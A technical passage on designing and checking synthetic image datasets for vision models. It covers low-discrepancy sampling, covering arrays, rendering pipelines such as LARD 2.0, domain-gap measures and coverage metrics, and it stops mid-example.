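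The US patent *Method for image analysis* applies low-discrepancy sequences to synthetic driving scenes. Its preferred method builds a new scene for every image, instead of filming one scene from many angles, and takes each value from such a sequence. A sequence can also be used to pick ready-made objects. For example, if each of 200 car models has its own slice of the range from 0 to 1, the next number in the sequence determines which car is used.

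Halton sequences have a serious weakness when there are many variables, because the later ones can be strongly correlated. The seventh and eighth variables use bases 17 and 19, so for the first 16 images their values are k/17 and k/19, where k is the image number, and they rise almost together. If they were rain and traffic density, heavy rain would appear only in heavy traffic. Their effects would be confounded, and nobody could tell which had caused a missed car. The patent proposes adding a random offset to each variable and wrapping any value above 1 back round to 0. That moves the pattern, but the two variables still rise together between wraps. Scrambling, which shuffles the digits within each base, breaks up the pattern better.

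Li and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much an even spread helps in practice. They counted a weather setting as a pass if a detector's F1 score, which combines missed vehicles and false alarms, was at least 0.65. Each method could test 8 settings when one condition varied, 24 when two did and 64 when three did. A statistical model then filled in the rest, and they checked 9,120 of its pass-or-fail predictions:

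| How the method chose its settings | Wrong predictions out of 9,120 |
|---|---|
| At random | 132 |
| As far as possible from earlier settings | 103 |
| From a coarse grid, refined step by step | 87 |
| Wherever a result would best settle the uncertain cases | 23 |

Spreading the combinations evenly worked moderately better than choosing them at random, and choosing them adaptively, based on earlier results, worked much better than either. But adaptive sampling concentrates on combinations near one detector's boundary between passing and failing, and that boundary doesn't transfer well to other detectors. When Li and colleagues used one detector's results to predict another's, the error rate rose from 0.95% to 34.5%. Adaptive sampling is therefore a good way to test one finished model, but a dataset for training or comparing several models needs a design that does not depend on any of them.

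### Even on which scale?

Most of these methods produce numbers between 0 and 1, which the designer converts into lux, metres or degrees. As with sun elevation, the choice of scale determines what counts as an even spread of values.

Illuminance from 1 to 100,000 lux again needs a logarithmic scale, since even steps in lux would put 90% of the images above 10,000 lux. Log-uniform sampling uses

lux = 10^(5u),

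where u is the number between 0 and 1. A value of u = 0.5 then gives 316 lux instead of about 50,000, and 20% of the images fall in each factor of ten: 1 to 10 lux, 10 to 100, and so on up to 100,000.

Uniform sampling of distance also depends on the scale used. For vehicles between 10 and 100 m away, even spacing in metres puts half of the images beyond 55 m. Even spacing in apparent size, which is proportional to 1/distance, puts half of them nearer than about 18 m. Even spacing on a logarithmic scale puts the midpoint at 32 m. The choice depends on where the detector needs the most examples. Small, distant vehicles are often hard to detect, which favours even spacing in metres, but an emergency-braking system may need more close views.

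Many programs describe three-dimensional orientation with yaw, pitch and roll, known as Euler angles. Drawing each angle uniformly doesn't give uniform orientations, because directions crowd together near straight up and straight down, as lines of longitude do near the poles. Uniform pitch between −90° and 90° puts a third of the images more than 60° above or below the horizon, but that region contains only 13% of all directions (1 − sin 60°), so it gets two and a half times its share. Instead, the designer can draw the sine of the pitch uniformly between −1 and 1 and convert it back to an angle, while leaving yaw and roll uniform.

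The correction matters for drones, spacecraft or objects that can tumble. It is unnecessary for cars on a flat road, which turn only in yaw. It hardly matters for a landing aircraft either, because within LARD 2.0's pitch limits of −15° to 5° the density varies by less than 4%.

### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of combinations that includes every group of t values at least once, where the designer chooses t. If t is 2, the array includes every pair. One image of a right-facing car in rain at dusk covers three pairs: right-facing with rain, right-facing with dusk, and rain with dusk. Because each image covers several pairs, a small set of images can cover them all.

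The vehicle detector has 24 pairs of orientation and light, 40 of orientation and weather, and 15 of light and weather, or 79 altogether. Covering them all takes at least 40 images, because each image can show only one orientation–weather pair. Forty are enough if there is one image for each of those pairs and the light levels are assigned as follows. The orientations are numbered 0 to 7, the weather types 0 to 4 and the light levels 0 to 2, and each image's light level is the remainder when the sum of its orientation and weather numbers is divided by 3. Every orientation and every weather type then appears in all three light levels.

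In exchange for this saving, the array leaves 80 of the 120 cells empty. It might include a right-facing car in rain by day, a right-facing car in fog at dusk, and a left-facing car in rain at dusk, but no right-facing car in rain at dusk.

A covering array also doesn't guarantee even coverage. *Fuzzy Adaptive Tuning of a Particle Swarm Optimization Algorithm* (2018) contrasts covering arrays, in which each combination of t values appears at least once, with the older orthogonal arrays, in which each appears equally often. An orthogonal array here would need at least 120 images, as many as the full grid, because the number of images would have to be divisible by 24, 40 and 15.

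| Design | Images of the vehicle | Cells filled, out of 120 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 120 | 120 | every cell, equally often |
| Independent draws | 120 | about 76 | none |
| Independent draws | about 644 on average | 120 | none fixed in advance |
| Latin hypercube | 120 | about 79 | each variable even on its own |
| Halton sequence | 120 | 120 | every cell, for these particular numbers of values |
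| Covering array, t = 2 | 40 | 40 | every pair at least once |

For larger problems, programs search for small arrays. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several of these programs, including ACTS and PICT.

### The Bosch study

Covering arrays came to perception from software testing. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) used them to choose discrete settings for simulated driving tests and searched over the continuous settings separately. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch developed a method that uses them to design image datasets.

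Their main example is a child crossing against the lights at a junction, in front of an approaching car. Experts described the scene with ten variables: time of day, haze or fog, road condition, sky, rain, reflections on the road, shadows on the road, and the type, pose and contrast of the person. Each variable has two to five values, which gives 11,520 combinations in total. The team then required wet or icy roads to have reflections, which removed 2,304 combinations and left 9,216.

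PICT covered all the remaining pairs with 21 tests, each a description of one image to render or photograph. This is very close to the minimum, because the five road conditions and four times of day alone form 20 pairs, each needing its own image. Covering all triples took 73 tests, all sets of four values 210, and all sets of six 1,224. PICT needed at most 11 seconds, even for sets of eight.

Gladisch and colleagues compared this with random drawing, repeating each experiment 100 times. Random sets of 21 tests missed about 28.5 of the 321 possible pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about 3.2. Sets of 100 usually covered every pair but sometimes missed one or two. Random drawing therefore does fairly well at first, covering about 91% of the pairs with 21 tests, but needs almost five times as many tests to cover the last few.

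A covering array can also build on existing data. The team already had eight scenarios, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs (54.5%). PICT added 15 tests to cover the rest. The total of 23 is only two more than starting from scratch would need, and the eight existing scenarios are still useful. The percentage of pairs covered can also be used to score an existing dataset.

The number of tests grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. A larger model of roads and lanes has 15 variables and 1.8 trillion combinations, but 420 tests cover all 6,604 pairs of values. When the team added road friction as a sixteenth variable with four values, the number of combinations quadrupled, but a new array still needed only 420 tests.

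Reusing the old tests was less simple because all 420 had normal friction, so PICT had to add 63 tests to cover the other three values. In another trial, the team assigned friction to the old tests at random, as if it had varied without anyone planning it. Nine of ten runs needed no extra tests, and the tenth needed one. This is a good reason to randomise everything a simulator can change, including variables the designer didn't list. If the simulator records their values, the data may already cover conditions that later turn out to matter.

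Gladisch and colleagues measured only coverage and did not run a pedestrian detector on the 21 scenes to see how many failures they would reveal. One image per pair is also too few to estimate how often a detector fails on that pair. They acknowledge that each description may need many images, especially for training.

### Do perception failures involve few variables?

Covering all pairs is a good way to find faults if most faults depend on only one or two variables. There is strong evidence that they do in ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that one or two parameters caused most of the failures it studied, and that all or nearly all involved six or fewer. It recommends covering combinations of four to six values for strong assurance and warns that covering pairs is not enough.

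This pattern makes sense for programs that people write. A programmer might write a faulty instruction that runs only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, and any test with both conditions would trigger it. A neural network usually has no such explicit rule for a nuisance condition. Instead, several small effects can add up to an error.

Suppose a detector gives a clearly visible car a confidence of 0.8 and reports any car above 0.3. Suppose also that rain, dusk, a dirty lens and partial occlusion each reduce the score by 0.15. With any three of these conditions, the score is 0.35 and the detector still finds the car. With all four, the score is 0.2 and it misses the car. A dataset that covers every combination of three conditions might still have no image with all four.

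Some researchers doubt that vision failures have simple causes. *Deep Nets* (2018) argues that for most visual tasks it is very hard to find a small number of hazards to isolate and test. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) similarly argues that computer vision models probably have many failure mechanisms that interact in complex ways.

The best evidence in favour of low-order testing concerns average accuracy. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) applied distortions such as blur, brightness and scaling to the inputs of five models, including an object detector for driving images and a traffic-sign classifier. Three distortions at six levels each (including none) give 216 combinations. They trained a predictor on the 91 combinations with at most two active distortions and used it to estimate accuracy on the 125 with three. The error was under 7 percentage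 points when they averaged over groups of combinations, and results were similar for four distortions. Where all three distortions were strong, the largest error was about 11 points.

So we can learn a lot about overall performance from pairs of distortions. But an estimate of average performance can be accurate even if the model does badly on a few combinations, and Arif and colleagues warn that their method may give wrong estimates when three or more distortions interact in ways that pairs don't reveal. They found that adding some three-way tests improved the predictions.

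Li and colleagues' results for vehicle detectors show that testing one condition at a time is not enough. Of 15 pairings of a detector with a single weather condition, only 5 had an intensity at which the detector fell below the required score. With two conditions together, 19 of 27 combinations did. With three, 19 of 21 did, but the three-condition grids also contain settings with only one or two active conditions, so the counts don't show how many failures needed all three.

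Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, tested the covering arrays themselves, although on a different task. They gave models a picture and a typed question and damaged both, using five kinds of image damage and five kinds of typing error, each at four strengths. This gives 400 joint conditions per question. Among the models tested, two Qwen models failed under at least one joint condition on 26–29% of the questions they had answered correctly when only the picture or only the text was damaged.

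Wan and Wang then asked what share of these vulnerable questions a tester would find with only 25 of the 400 tests. Choosing tests at random found about 43%, and using arrays that cover all pairs found 53–57%. Starting with the strongest damage found 65–68%, and ordering tests based on other models' failures found about 80%. Even the best of 64 arrays found slightly fewer than starting with the strongest damage.

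Pairwise coverage did better than chance but missed almost half of the vulnerable questions. This result comes from damaged typed questions, so it may not carry over exactly to vehicle detection, but it is a clear reason not to treat a complete set of pairs as a complete test.

Evidence from automated driving offers some support for covering combinations of three variables. NIST quotes an experiment by Klück and colleagues (2023) in which tests covering all triples found every listed type of fault, while random and search-based testing did not always. In slides on real perception failures, NIST (2023) also counts three factors in a case where sensors missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians: the car's angle, the rain and the sun's direction.

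Other results are harder to interpret. *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2021) applied pairwise combinations of image changes to two steering models. The resulting images activated more of the models' neurons than images from a rival method did. The team did not count steering errors, though, and activating more neurons doesn't necessarily reveal more faults. They left a comparison with random testing for later work.

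On this evidence, covering all pairs is a sensible minimum for a perception dataset, and covering all triples is better where the budget allows. The Bosch example needed only 73 tests to cover all triples. A designer can also use a variable-strength array, which covers all pairs, plus triples among variables likely to interact, such as rain, sun direction and vehicle orientation. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes covering arrays as a good fit for testing object detectors, but notes that testers typically combine them with random sampling, which can reach some combinations the array leaves out.

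### Ruling out combinations

Some combinations can't occur, and images of them waste money or teach the model something false. If the vehicle detector's dataset also had a variable for whether the sun is in view, the designer would exclude combinations of night and visible sun. Constraints like this also keep coverage figures accurate, because impossible combinations would otherwise always count as gaps.

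The designer should apply constraints while choosing the combinations, because deleting an impossible test afterwards might also remove valid pairs that appear in no other test. In the Bosch example, each test covers 45 pairs of values, one for each pair of its ten variables. PICT accepts constraints as input and builds an array from permitted combinations only.

Discarding forbidden combinations from random draws can make some values of a variable rarer than others. Suppose a program draws the Bosch variables evenly and discards every scene with a wet or icy road but no reflections. Each of the five road conditions starts with 20% of the scenes, but wet and icy roads lose half of theirs. Of the remaining scenes, wet and icy roads make up 12.5% each, and the other three conditions 25% each.

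Conditional sampling avoids this by drawing the variables in order. The program first picks a road condition, each with a 20% chance, and then picks a reflection value that the condition allows. Road conditions stay even, but 70% of the scenes now have reflections. To make reflections even as well, the program can add them to only one in six scenes with the three road conditions that don't require them, which lowers the total to 50%. Conditional sampling also works for numerical limits. In LARD 2.0, the roll limits depend on distance, so a program can draw the distance first and then a roll angle within the limits for that distance.

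A constraint can exclude situations that are rare but real. Li and colleagues allow only one kind of falling precipitation per scene, so their grids never combine rain with falling snow. That is reasonable for an experiment, but rain and snow can fall together as sleet. *Method for image analysis* gives the example of keeping bicycles within 5° of the direction of traffic. A dataset with that rule would have no cyclists turning across the road, which is one of the situations where detecting them matters most.

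Even the Bosch constraint may not always hold on real roads, since a damp surface under a grey sky may have no visible reflections. Gladisch and colleagues say they included it only as an illustration. A rule that rain excludes direct sun, which seems equally natural, would remove sunlit showers and therefore the combination of rain and sun in NIST's three-factor failure.

Automatic rules have similar problems. The patent suggests taking the minimum and maximum of a parameter from real images, which excludes any condition nobody has yet recorded. Arif and colleagues suggest filtering out combinations of distortions whose images differ too much from the originals, but they found that two distorted images could have the same score even when only one was recognisable.

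The designer should record the reason for excluding each combination. Sun at midnight is impossible at most latitudes, though not in an Arctic summer. Snow may be outside the operational design domain (ODD), in which case the designer has to revisit the exclusion if the ODD changes. Sleet may be missing only because the simulator can't render it, in which case the combinations that include it are still required and their absence is a gap in coverage.

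## Producing and checking the images

A sampling design produces a list of combinations, such as a right-facing car in rain at dusk. A program can turn each entry into a labelled image with little human help, but the image may not match the entry. The car may be behind a wall, for example, or the rain may be invisible.

### From one cell to a labelled image

The first step is to create a scenario record, a short file that gives every variable a value. For a right-facing car in rain at dusk, it might put the car 20 m away at a bearing of 20°, with a heading of 110° relative to the camera's direction. It would also set a sun elevation of −3°, the rainfall, the headlamps, the car model and a random seed. The seed is the starting number for the program's random choices, and recording it lets the developer rebuild the same scene later.

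*Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind built around CARLA, a driving simulator. Configuration files list the vehicles, traffic and sensors. The simulator runs the scene and saves the sensor data and the position of every object. A separate program then writes the labels. Two sample datasets totalling nearly a terabyte took less than an hour to produce.

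Assembling the scene can change the values in the record. For example, if the program turns the car to line up with a side street at 85° to the camera's direction, the view angle becomes 65°, which falls in a diagonal sector instead of the right-facing one.

Next, the renderer calculates the light that reaches each pixel, often for an ideal camera. In *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, Hagn (2024) adds the blur, colour fringes and sensor noise of a real camera, then applies automatic exposure and converts the result to 8-bit pixel values. Tuning these effects to match real recordings improved a model's performance on real images by over 7%. The exposure step matters most in the dusk and night cells, where a bright, noise-free image is unrealistic.

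The program labels the image by projecting each car's outline into it from the car's stored position, but hidden cars have stored positions too. CARLA doesn't directly report whether something blocks the camera's view of an object, so Hallyburton and colleagues compare each object's expected distance with the distance the simulated depth sensor measures. If the car should be 20 m away and the sensor measures 12 m, something is in front of it. Their program removes fully hidden objects from the labels. Without this step, a detector would be penalized for missing objects that aren't visible in the image, especially in crowded scenes.

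Finally, the program should store the values measured in the finished scene alongside the requested ones. The measured values include the view angle, the visible share of the car, its width in pixels and the mean brightness. Coverage counts should use these measured values, or the car on the side street will count towards the wrong cell.

### How precisely each tool controls light and orientation

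Image generators differ most in how they handle light. Physically based renderers simulate the paths of light rays, including reflections from wet roads. Game engines simplify this simulation to produce many images per second. Robotics simulators use both approaches. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's Isaac Sim uses ray tracing, while Gazebo Classic uses simplified rendering and an idealised camera. Virtual globes such as Google Earth drape satellite photographs over a model of the terrain. Generative models, trained on large image collections, usually take text instructions.

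| Tool | Control of illumination | Control of orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Physically based renderer | Numeric settings for sun and lamps, realistic reflections | Exact |
| Game engine | Numeric settings, approximate shadows and reflections | Exact, unless simulated traffic has to follow the lanes |
| Flight simulator | Adjustable time, cloud and weather | Exact aircraft pose, but the runway may be a few metres out of place |
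| Virtual globe | Little: no variable weather, limited night scenes | As for a flight simulator |
| Generative model | Usually a phrase such as "golden hour" | Fairly good with a 3D layout as a guide, loose with text alone |

A virtual globe's light is hard to change because the ground texture already contains the shadows from the moment of the photograph.

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative system from NVIDIA that combines numeric and verbal control. A program draws the lanes and a 3D box for each vehicle as the camera would see them, and the model turns this drawing into a realistic video. A text prompt sets the weather or time of day. A language model rewrites the prompt to give seven versions of each recorded clip: golden hour, morning, night, rainy, snowy, sunny and foggy.

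This works well for placing a car but gives only vague control over the light. "Golden hour" covers a range of sun elevations, and a prompt can't reliably set the sun at −3° instead of −6°. Doğan and colleagues' generator is an exception because it takes sun elevation as an input. Each rewrite also changes either the time of day or the weather, so a clip of rain at night has to come from an original that was already rainy or already dark. Making seven versions of every clip therefore doesn't guarantee that every combination of time and weather appears.

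### LARD 2.0: one scenario file, five image sources

The aircraft-landing dataset LARD 2.0 is a well-documented example of the whole process. Bougacha and colleagues write each scenario to one text file, which every image source can read. A header gives the image size (1,024 × 1,024 pixels) and field of view (60°). Each entry below it gives an airport, runway, date and time, and six numbers for the aircraft's position and attitude.

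The published example, an approach to Toulouse, gives a pitch of 86.1. The permitted range is −15° to 5°, so the file presumably measures pitch from straight down, which would put this value at 3.9° below the horizon. Anyone measuring coverage from these files has to convert the pitch values first.

The same file goes to three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). The aircraft's pose is the same in all five images of a scene, so differences between them come from the sources.

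The runway's position differs slightly between sources, however. The team began with an open database of runway corners, whose positions were also typically wrong by a few metres. A sideways error of 3 m is about 9.5 pixels from 280 m away but less than half a pixel from 6 km, so uncorrected labels would have been worst just before landing.

The tools themselves couldn't provide better coordinates. In a virtual globe a runway is only part of the ground photograph, and the simulators' own data were inaccessible, poorly documented or not good enough. So the team calibrated each source in four steps:

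1. They placed a virtual camera above each runway threshold, pointing straight down and aligned with the runway.
2. They reviewed the images by hand and discarded runways with missing or unclear markings.
3. They labelled the threshold stripes in 500 images and trained a detector to find them in the rest. The edge of the stripes gives two corners of the runway.
4. They converted the corners' pixel positions back to latitude and longitude, using the known position of the camera.

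This produced a separate corner database for each source. A program could then label all of a source's images in a few minutes. However, a mistake in step 3 for one runway affects every image of that runway from that source. Checking a random sample of images could miss such a mistake, so it is better to check at least one image per runway.

The team divided the approach into three distance segments and drew ten random poses per segment for each runway, sampling every parameter uniformly within its range. That gives 30 images per runway. With about 980 runways, the team planned roughly 30,000 images per source.

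The resulting images are spread evenly across the segments but not across the runway's apparent sizes. The runway's width in the image grows ninefold over the nearest segment, which runs from 2,500 m to 280 m from the threshold. About a tenth of that segment lies within 500 m of the threshold, so on average one image in 30 shows the runway from within that distance. A designer who wanted more close views could divide the nearest segment further or sample distances on a logarithmic scale.

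### How rejected images undo even coverage

The five sources should have produced nearly 150,000 images, at about 30,000 each. Quality control removed roughly a quarter, leaving about 110,000. The losses varied by source, with about 18,000 images left from Bing Maps and about 26,000 from Flight Simulator. In some rejected images, the pose had put the aircraft inside a hill or below the ground. In others, the runway markings were missing or the runway's surface rose and fell every few tens of metres.

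These faults are unlikely to be spread evenly across the cells. At 6 km from the threshold, the lowest permitted approach path is about 200 m above the runway and the highest about 570 m. A 300 m hill there would remove the low approaches and leave the high ones. The dataset would then have too few low approaches over hilly ground, where a pilot might particularly want help. Bougacha and colleagues give the remaining totals by source, so anyone who wants the losses by distance or angle has to count the images again.

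Before rendering any images, the team had also dropped 40 airports from its initial list of the world's 300 busiest because their satellite pictures were poor, although aircraft still land there.

Even when the overall rejection rate is low, some combinations of conditions can lose a large share of their images. Suppose the vehicle detector's developer renders 100 images for each of the 120 combinations of orientation, light and weather, and then rejects 3% of the 12,000 images. If the 360 rejected images are spread evenly, every combination keeps 97. If they all come from the eight combinations with fog at night, those combinations keep only 55 each.

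Automatic filters can cause this kind of clustering. Ren and colleagues checked their clips for faults using a vision-language model, which answers questions about images or video, and discarded 3% of them. The first fault on the model's list was "object disappearance". A car driving away into thick fog disappears from view, so a filter like this could reject correct images of fog.

The developer can generate replacements for the rejected images until every cell is full again, but this restores only the number of images. If the filter rejects images with the thickest fog, the replacements will mostly show thinner fog. The developer should therefore compare the values of the variables before and after filtering, as well as the number of images in each cell.

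### Checking that the requested condition appears

With a renderer, most checks are simple measurements. A program can compare the brightness of a dusk image with that of the same scene at noon, or check that the sun is in view when the record says it should be. Fog allows a more precise test. In uniform fog, an object's contrast falls with distance d as

contrast = clear-air contrast × e^(−βd),

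where β is the density of the fog. If β is 0.03 per metre, a car 20 m away keeps 55% of its contrast and a car 100 m away keeps 5%. An image with the same haze over both cars fails the test, even if it looks foggy at a glance.

Generative models need more checking because they may change the scene along with the light. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) gives examples of failed edits. In one, a request to change sunny weather to cloudy had no effect. In another, the weather changed, but so did the positions and colours of the cars.

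The second failure is worse for testing because it confounds weather with traffic. Suppose an edit to dusk also erases one car in ten, while the labels are kept from the original image. Even a perfect detector would then appear to miss 10% of the cars at dusk.

In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) tested how often such edits succeed. They used six tools to add fog, rain, snow or night to each of 40 clear daytime road photographs. Three vision-language models then judged whether the condition looked convincing and whether the rest of the scene had stayed the same. The models accepted 95% of the images from the best generative editor, Alibaba's Qwen, but only 26% from the best rule-based tool, which changes pixels by fixed formulas.

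When the judges rejected an image from the rule-based tool, it was nearly always because it looked artificial. Two thirds of the rejected Qwen images were rejected only because the scene had changed, so the cars still need to be checked even when the weather looks better.

One judge accepted 44% of the edited images, while the other two accepted 72% and 76%. The judges also rejected some real photographs, accepting 93% of those taken in rain and 92% of those taken in snow, compared with 100% of those taken at night. A developer who used this jury as a filter would therefore lose a small share of the images in the rain and snow cells even if every image were perfect. Ruck and colleagues had no human judges and didn't test whether an edit produces a specified strength of rain or fog, so an accepted "rain" image could show drizzle or a downpour.

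Some projects check the layout separately. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), which edits driving scenes, compares edges before and after removing an object, and also asks a vision-language model about visible faults. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) runs a 3D detector on the generated video and compares the boxes it finds with the real ones. Two boxes match if their overlap is at least 20% of their combined volume. This standard is loose, since a 4.5 m car could be 3 m too far forward and still pass. A car facing the opposite way fills the same box, so a cell defined by orientation needs a separate check on heading.

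Another approach is to relabel the images after editing. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), a general-purpose detector drew new boxes around the vehicles, while the class labels came from the original images. The team also removed images with invented vehicles, distorted outlines or merged objects. New boxes correct for cars that moved during editing, but the labelling detector may miss the same cars as the model under test. If neither finds a dark car at dusk, the test records no error. People should therefore check a sample of the labels in the hardest cells.

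### Results from generated training images

Generated images have produced measurable gains in bad weather and at night. Ren and colleagues trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, then added either images altered by rule-based filters or their own generated clips. They tested all the versions on separate real recordings. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, and each is the better of two mixing ratios:

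| Test conditions | Real clips only | With rule-based filters | With generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.573 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.563 | 0.581 |

The filters achieved about half of the improvement at much lower cost. The generated clips also helped less as real data increased. In fog, their benefit fell from 9.4% with 2,000 real clips to 2.4% with 20,000. The generator was trained on about 20,000 hours of NVIDIA's recordings, so part of the gain probably came from real driving that the lane detector wasn't trained on directly.

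Results for night-time pedestrian detection are less encouraging. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) reports that one detector's average miss rate rose from 14% by day to 20% at night. The study converted daytime photographs into night scenes with several generative methods and retrained two detectors. Only Contrastive-SDXL improved on daytime-only training without real night images. Adding real night images equal to 20% of the synthetic set brought the miss rate down to 14%. A competing method altered some structures and made others too dark to see.

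### The domain gap and how to measure it

Even images that pass all these checks can leave a domain gap. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) lists many possible causes, including lighting, sensor characteristics, backgrounds and the arrangement of objects. Synthetic images also tend to have less fine texture than real ones.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead testers. It can give false confidence by being easier than reality and hiding failures, or raise false alarms by producing failures that don't happen on real roads.

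One way to measure the gap is to compare the images themselves. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes both sets of images through a neural network trained on everyday photographs, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. It then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the real (r) and synthetic (s) features:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_rΣ_s)^½).

Lower scores are better, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports that the score fell from 245.9 to 37.7 when scenes reconstructed from real camera recordings replaced CARLA's standard graphics. But Ren and colleagues point out that reconstructed scenes stay close to the original recording and can't easily show new weather or light. Reconstruction therefore narrows the gap mainly in cells that somebody has already filmed.

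FID is also a poor fit for an evenly filled dataset. It compares whole collections, so a difference in the mix of conditions raises the score. Even real photographs, if selected to fill every cell evenly, would have an FID well above zero against ordinary traffic recordings. Comparing images within a single cell would avoid this, but 100 images are too few for a reliable estimate. More seriously, Hagn found that a training set with a lower FID can produce a model that performs worse on real images.

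A more direct method is to train one model on synthetic images and another on real ones, then test both on the same real images. Hagn compares the two models' per-image scores by measuring how far one set would have to shift to match the other. This can show, for example, that the synthetic-trained model does well on easy scenes and badly on hard ones, which an average would hide. The result depends on which kind of image is used for testing, so it doesn't show how well a model trained on real images would perform on synthetic ones, which a developer who plans to test on synthetic images needs to know.

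The most direct comparison for testing pairs each real scene with a synthetic copy. Even then, similar model outputs for the two can be misleading. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared 96 real road images with copies from ten generators, using three driving models. For each image, they searched for a small pixel change that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The changed pixels indicate which parts of the scene the output depends on.

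In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons (15%), the copy looked good and the model gave similar output, but there was a large difference in which parts of the scene it relied on. A steering model might, for example, give the same angle while relying on the lane markings in the photograph and on the sky in the copy. The team defined "good" and "large" by ranking the comparisons against each other, so the 15% is not an absolute failure rate. The method for finding the important pixels is also noisy. But on separate scenes, agreement between outputs was almost unrelated to agreement between the important pixels, so similar outputs are weak evidence that the model relied on similar pixels.

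Unrealistic images add to a cell's count but do not cover the condition it represents. If a simulator draws rain as grey streaks over a dry road, 100 such images fill the rain cell, but a detector trained on them learns about grey streaks rather than real rain. Testing a detector on these images may also reveal little about how it performs in real rain.

### Three ways to reduce the problem

One way to narrow the gap between synthetic and real data is to mix in real images. Tao and Choi (2026), in *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real*, conclude from tests on industrial parts that rendering more images doesn't close the gap by itself, and that a small amount of real data can matter more. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite studies in which adding a few real images to a synthetic set substantially improved detectors. They suggest that real images may stop a model from relying on rendering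 artefacts, but describe the reason as an open question.

If all the daytime images are real and all the dusk images are synthetic, light and image source are confounded, so a lower score at dusk could come from the darkness or from the renderer. Including some synthetic daytime images and some real dusk images would help separate the two effects.

A second approach is to use several renderers, as LARD 2.0 does, so that a model can't rely on the quirks of one. This works only for conditions that at least some of the renderers can show, and the renderers may share faults. Hofmeijer and colleagues also cite several studies in which adding variety helped more than adding realism. That is a reason not to spend the whole budget on one very realistic simulator.

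The third is to collect real images for a few selected cells and compare the results there. Suppose a detector finds about 80% of cars in both the real and the synthetic images of a cell. With 100 cars in each set, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. Only a gap of about 11 points or more would stand out clearly. Checking ten cells this way takes 1,000 real images, compared with 12,000 for all 120.

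Which cells the developer checks matters more than how many. Clear daylight is the easiest condition to film and probably the easiest to render, so agreement between real and synthetic results there is weak evidence that they will agree for rain at dusk. The developer should include some of the cells that are hardest to render, such as wet roads under headlamps. If the real and synthetic results differ in one of those cells, the developer should treat similar cells as uncovered until better images are available.

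## Measuring how much of the space a dataset covers

The simplest coverage score is the share of required cells that have enough images. A program can calculate it after measuring the nuisance variables in every finished image. The score depends heavily on how the developer divides each variable into intervals and how many images count as enough.

### Interval widths and minimum counts

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 images at random, evenly across the ranges of distance, view angle and sun elevation. Dividing each variable into k equal intervals gives M = k³ cells, and the expected share of cells with at least one image is

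1 − (1 − 1/M)^1000.

| Intervals per variable | Cells | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 12% |

Every row uses the same 1,000 images. A developer can raise the coverage score just by widening the intervals, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same intervals.

An interval is narrow enough if the model performs about equally well throughout it. To check, a tester can split the interval in half and compare the error rates. Suppose a detector misses 5% of cars when the sun is 0° to 3° below the horizon, and 20% when it is 3° to 6° below. A single interval for all of civil twilight would hide that difference.

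The minimum count matters too. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, give partial credit when a type of driving scene has too few examples:

coverage of a scene type = min(n, c) / n,

where c is the number of examples and n is the number wanted. Their recordings from Singapore contain 116,838 snapshots of driving on a straight road and 287 of driving on a roundabout. If n were 100, both would score 100%. If n were 1,000, the roundabout would score 29%.

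A list of the empty cells is more useful than the score because the developer can use it to decide what to generate next, but it can have thousands of entries. Slides from EASA (2024) describe a search for "maximum uncovered patterns", the most general combinations with too few examples. If the vehicle detector's dataset had no images of rain at night, this search would return one entry, "night, rain", instead of a separate entry for each of the eight orientations. According to the slides, the result depends on the chosen threshold, and the method works best with a small number of variables that have named values.

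### Coverage of pairs and triples

Instead of whole cells, a developer can count pairs or triples of values, as covering arrays do. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a dataset D as

CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|,

where D_t is the set of combinations of t values that appear in the dataset, U_t is the set of all valid ones, and the vertical bars mean the number of members.

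As an example, take a small ODD with three light levels (day, dusk and night), two types of weather (dry and rain) and two views of a car (rear and side). It has 12 cells. It also has 6 pairs of light and weather, 6 of light and view, and 4 of weather and view, or 16 pairs altogether. The training set has four images and the test set has two:

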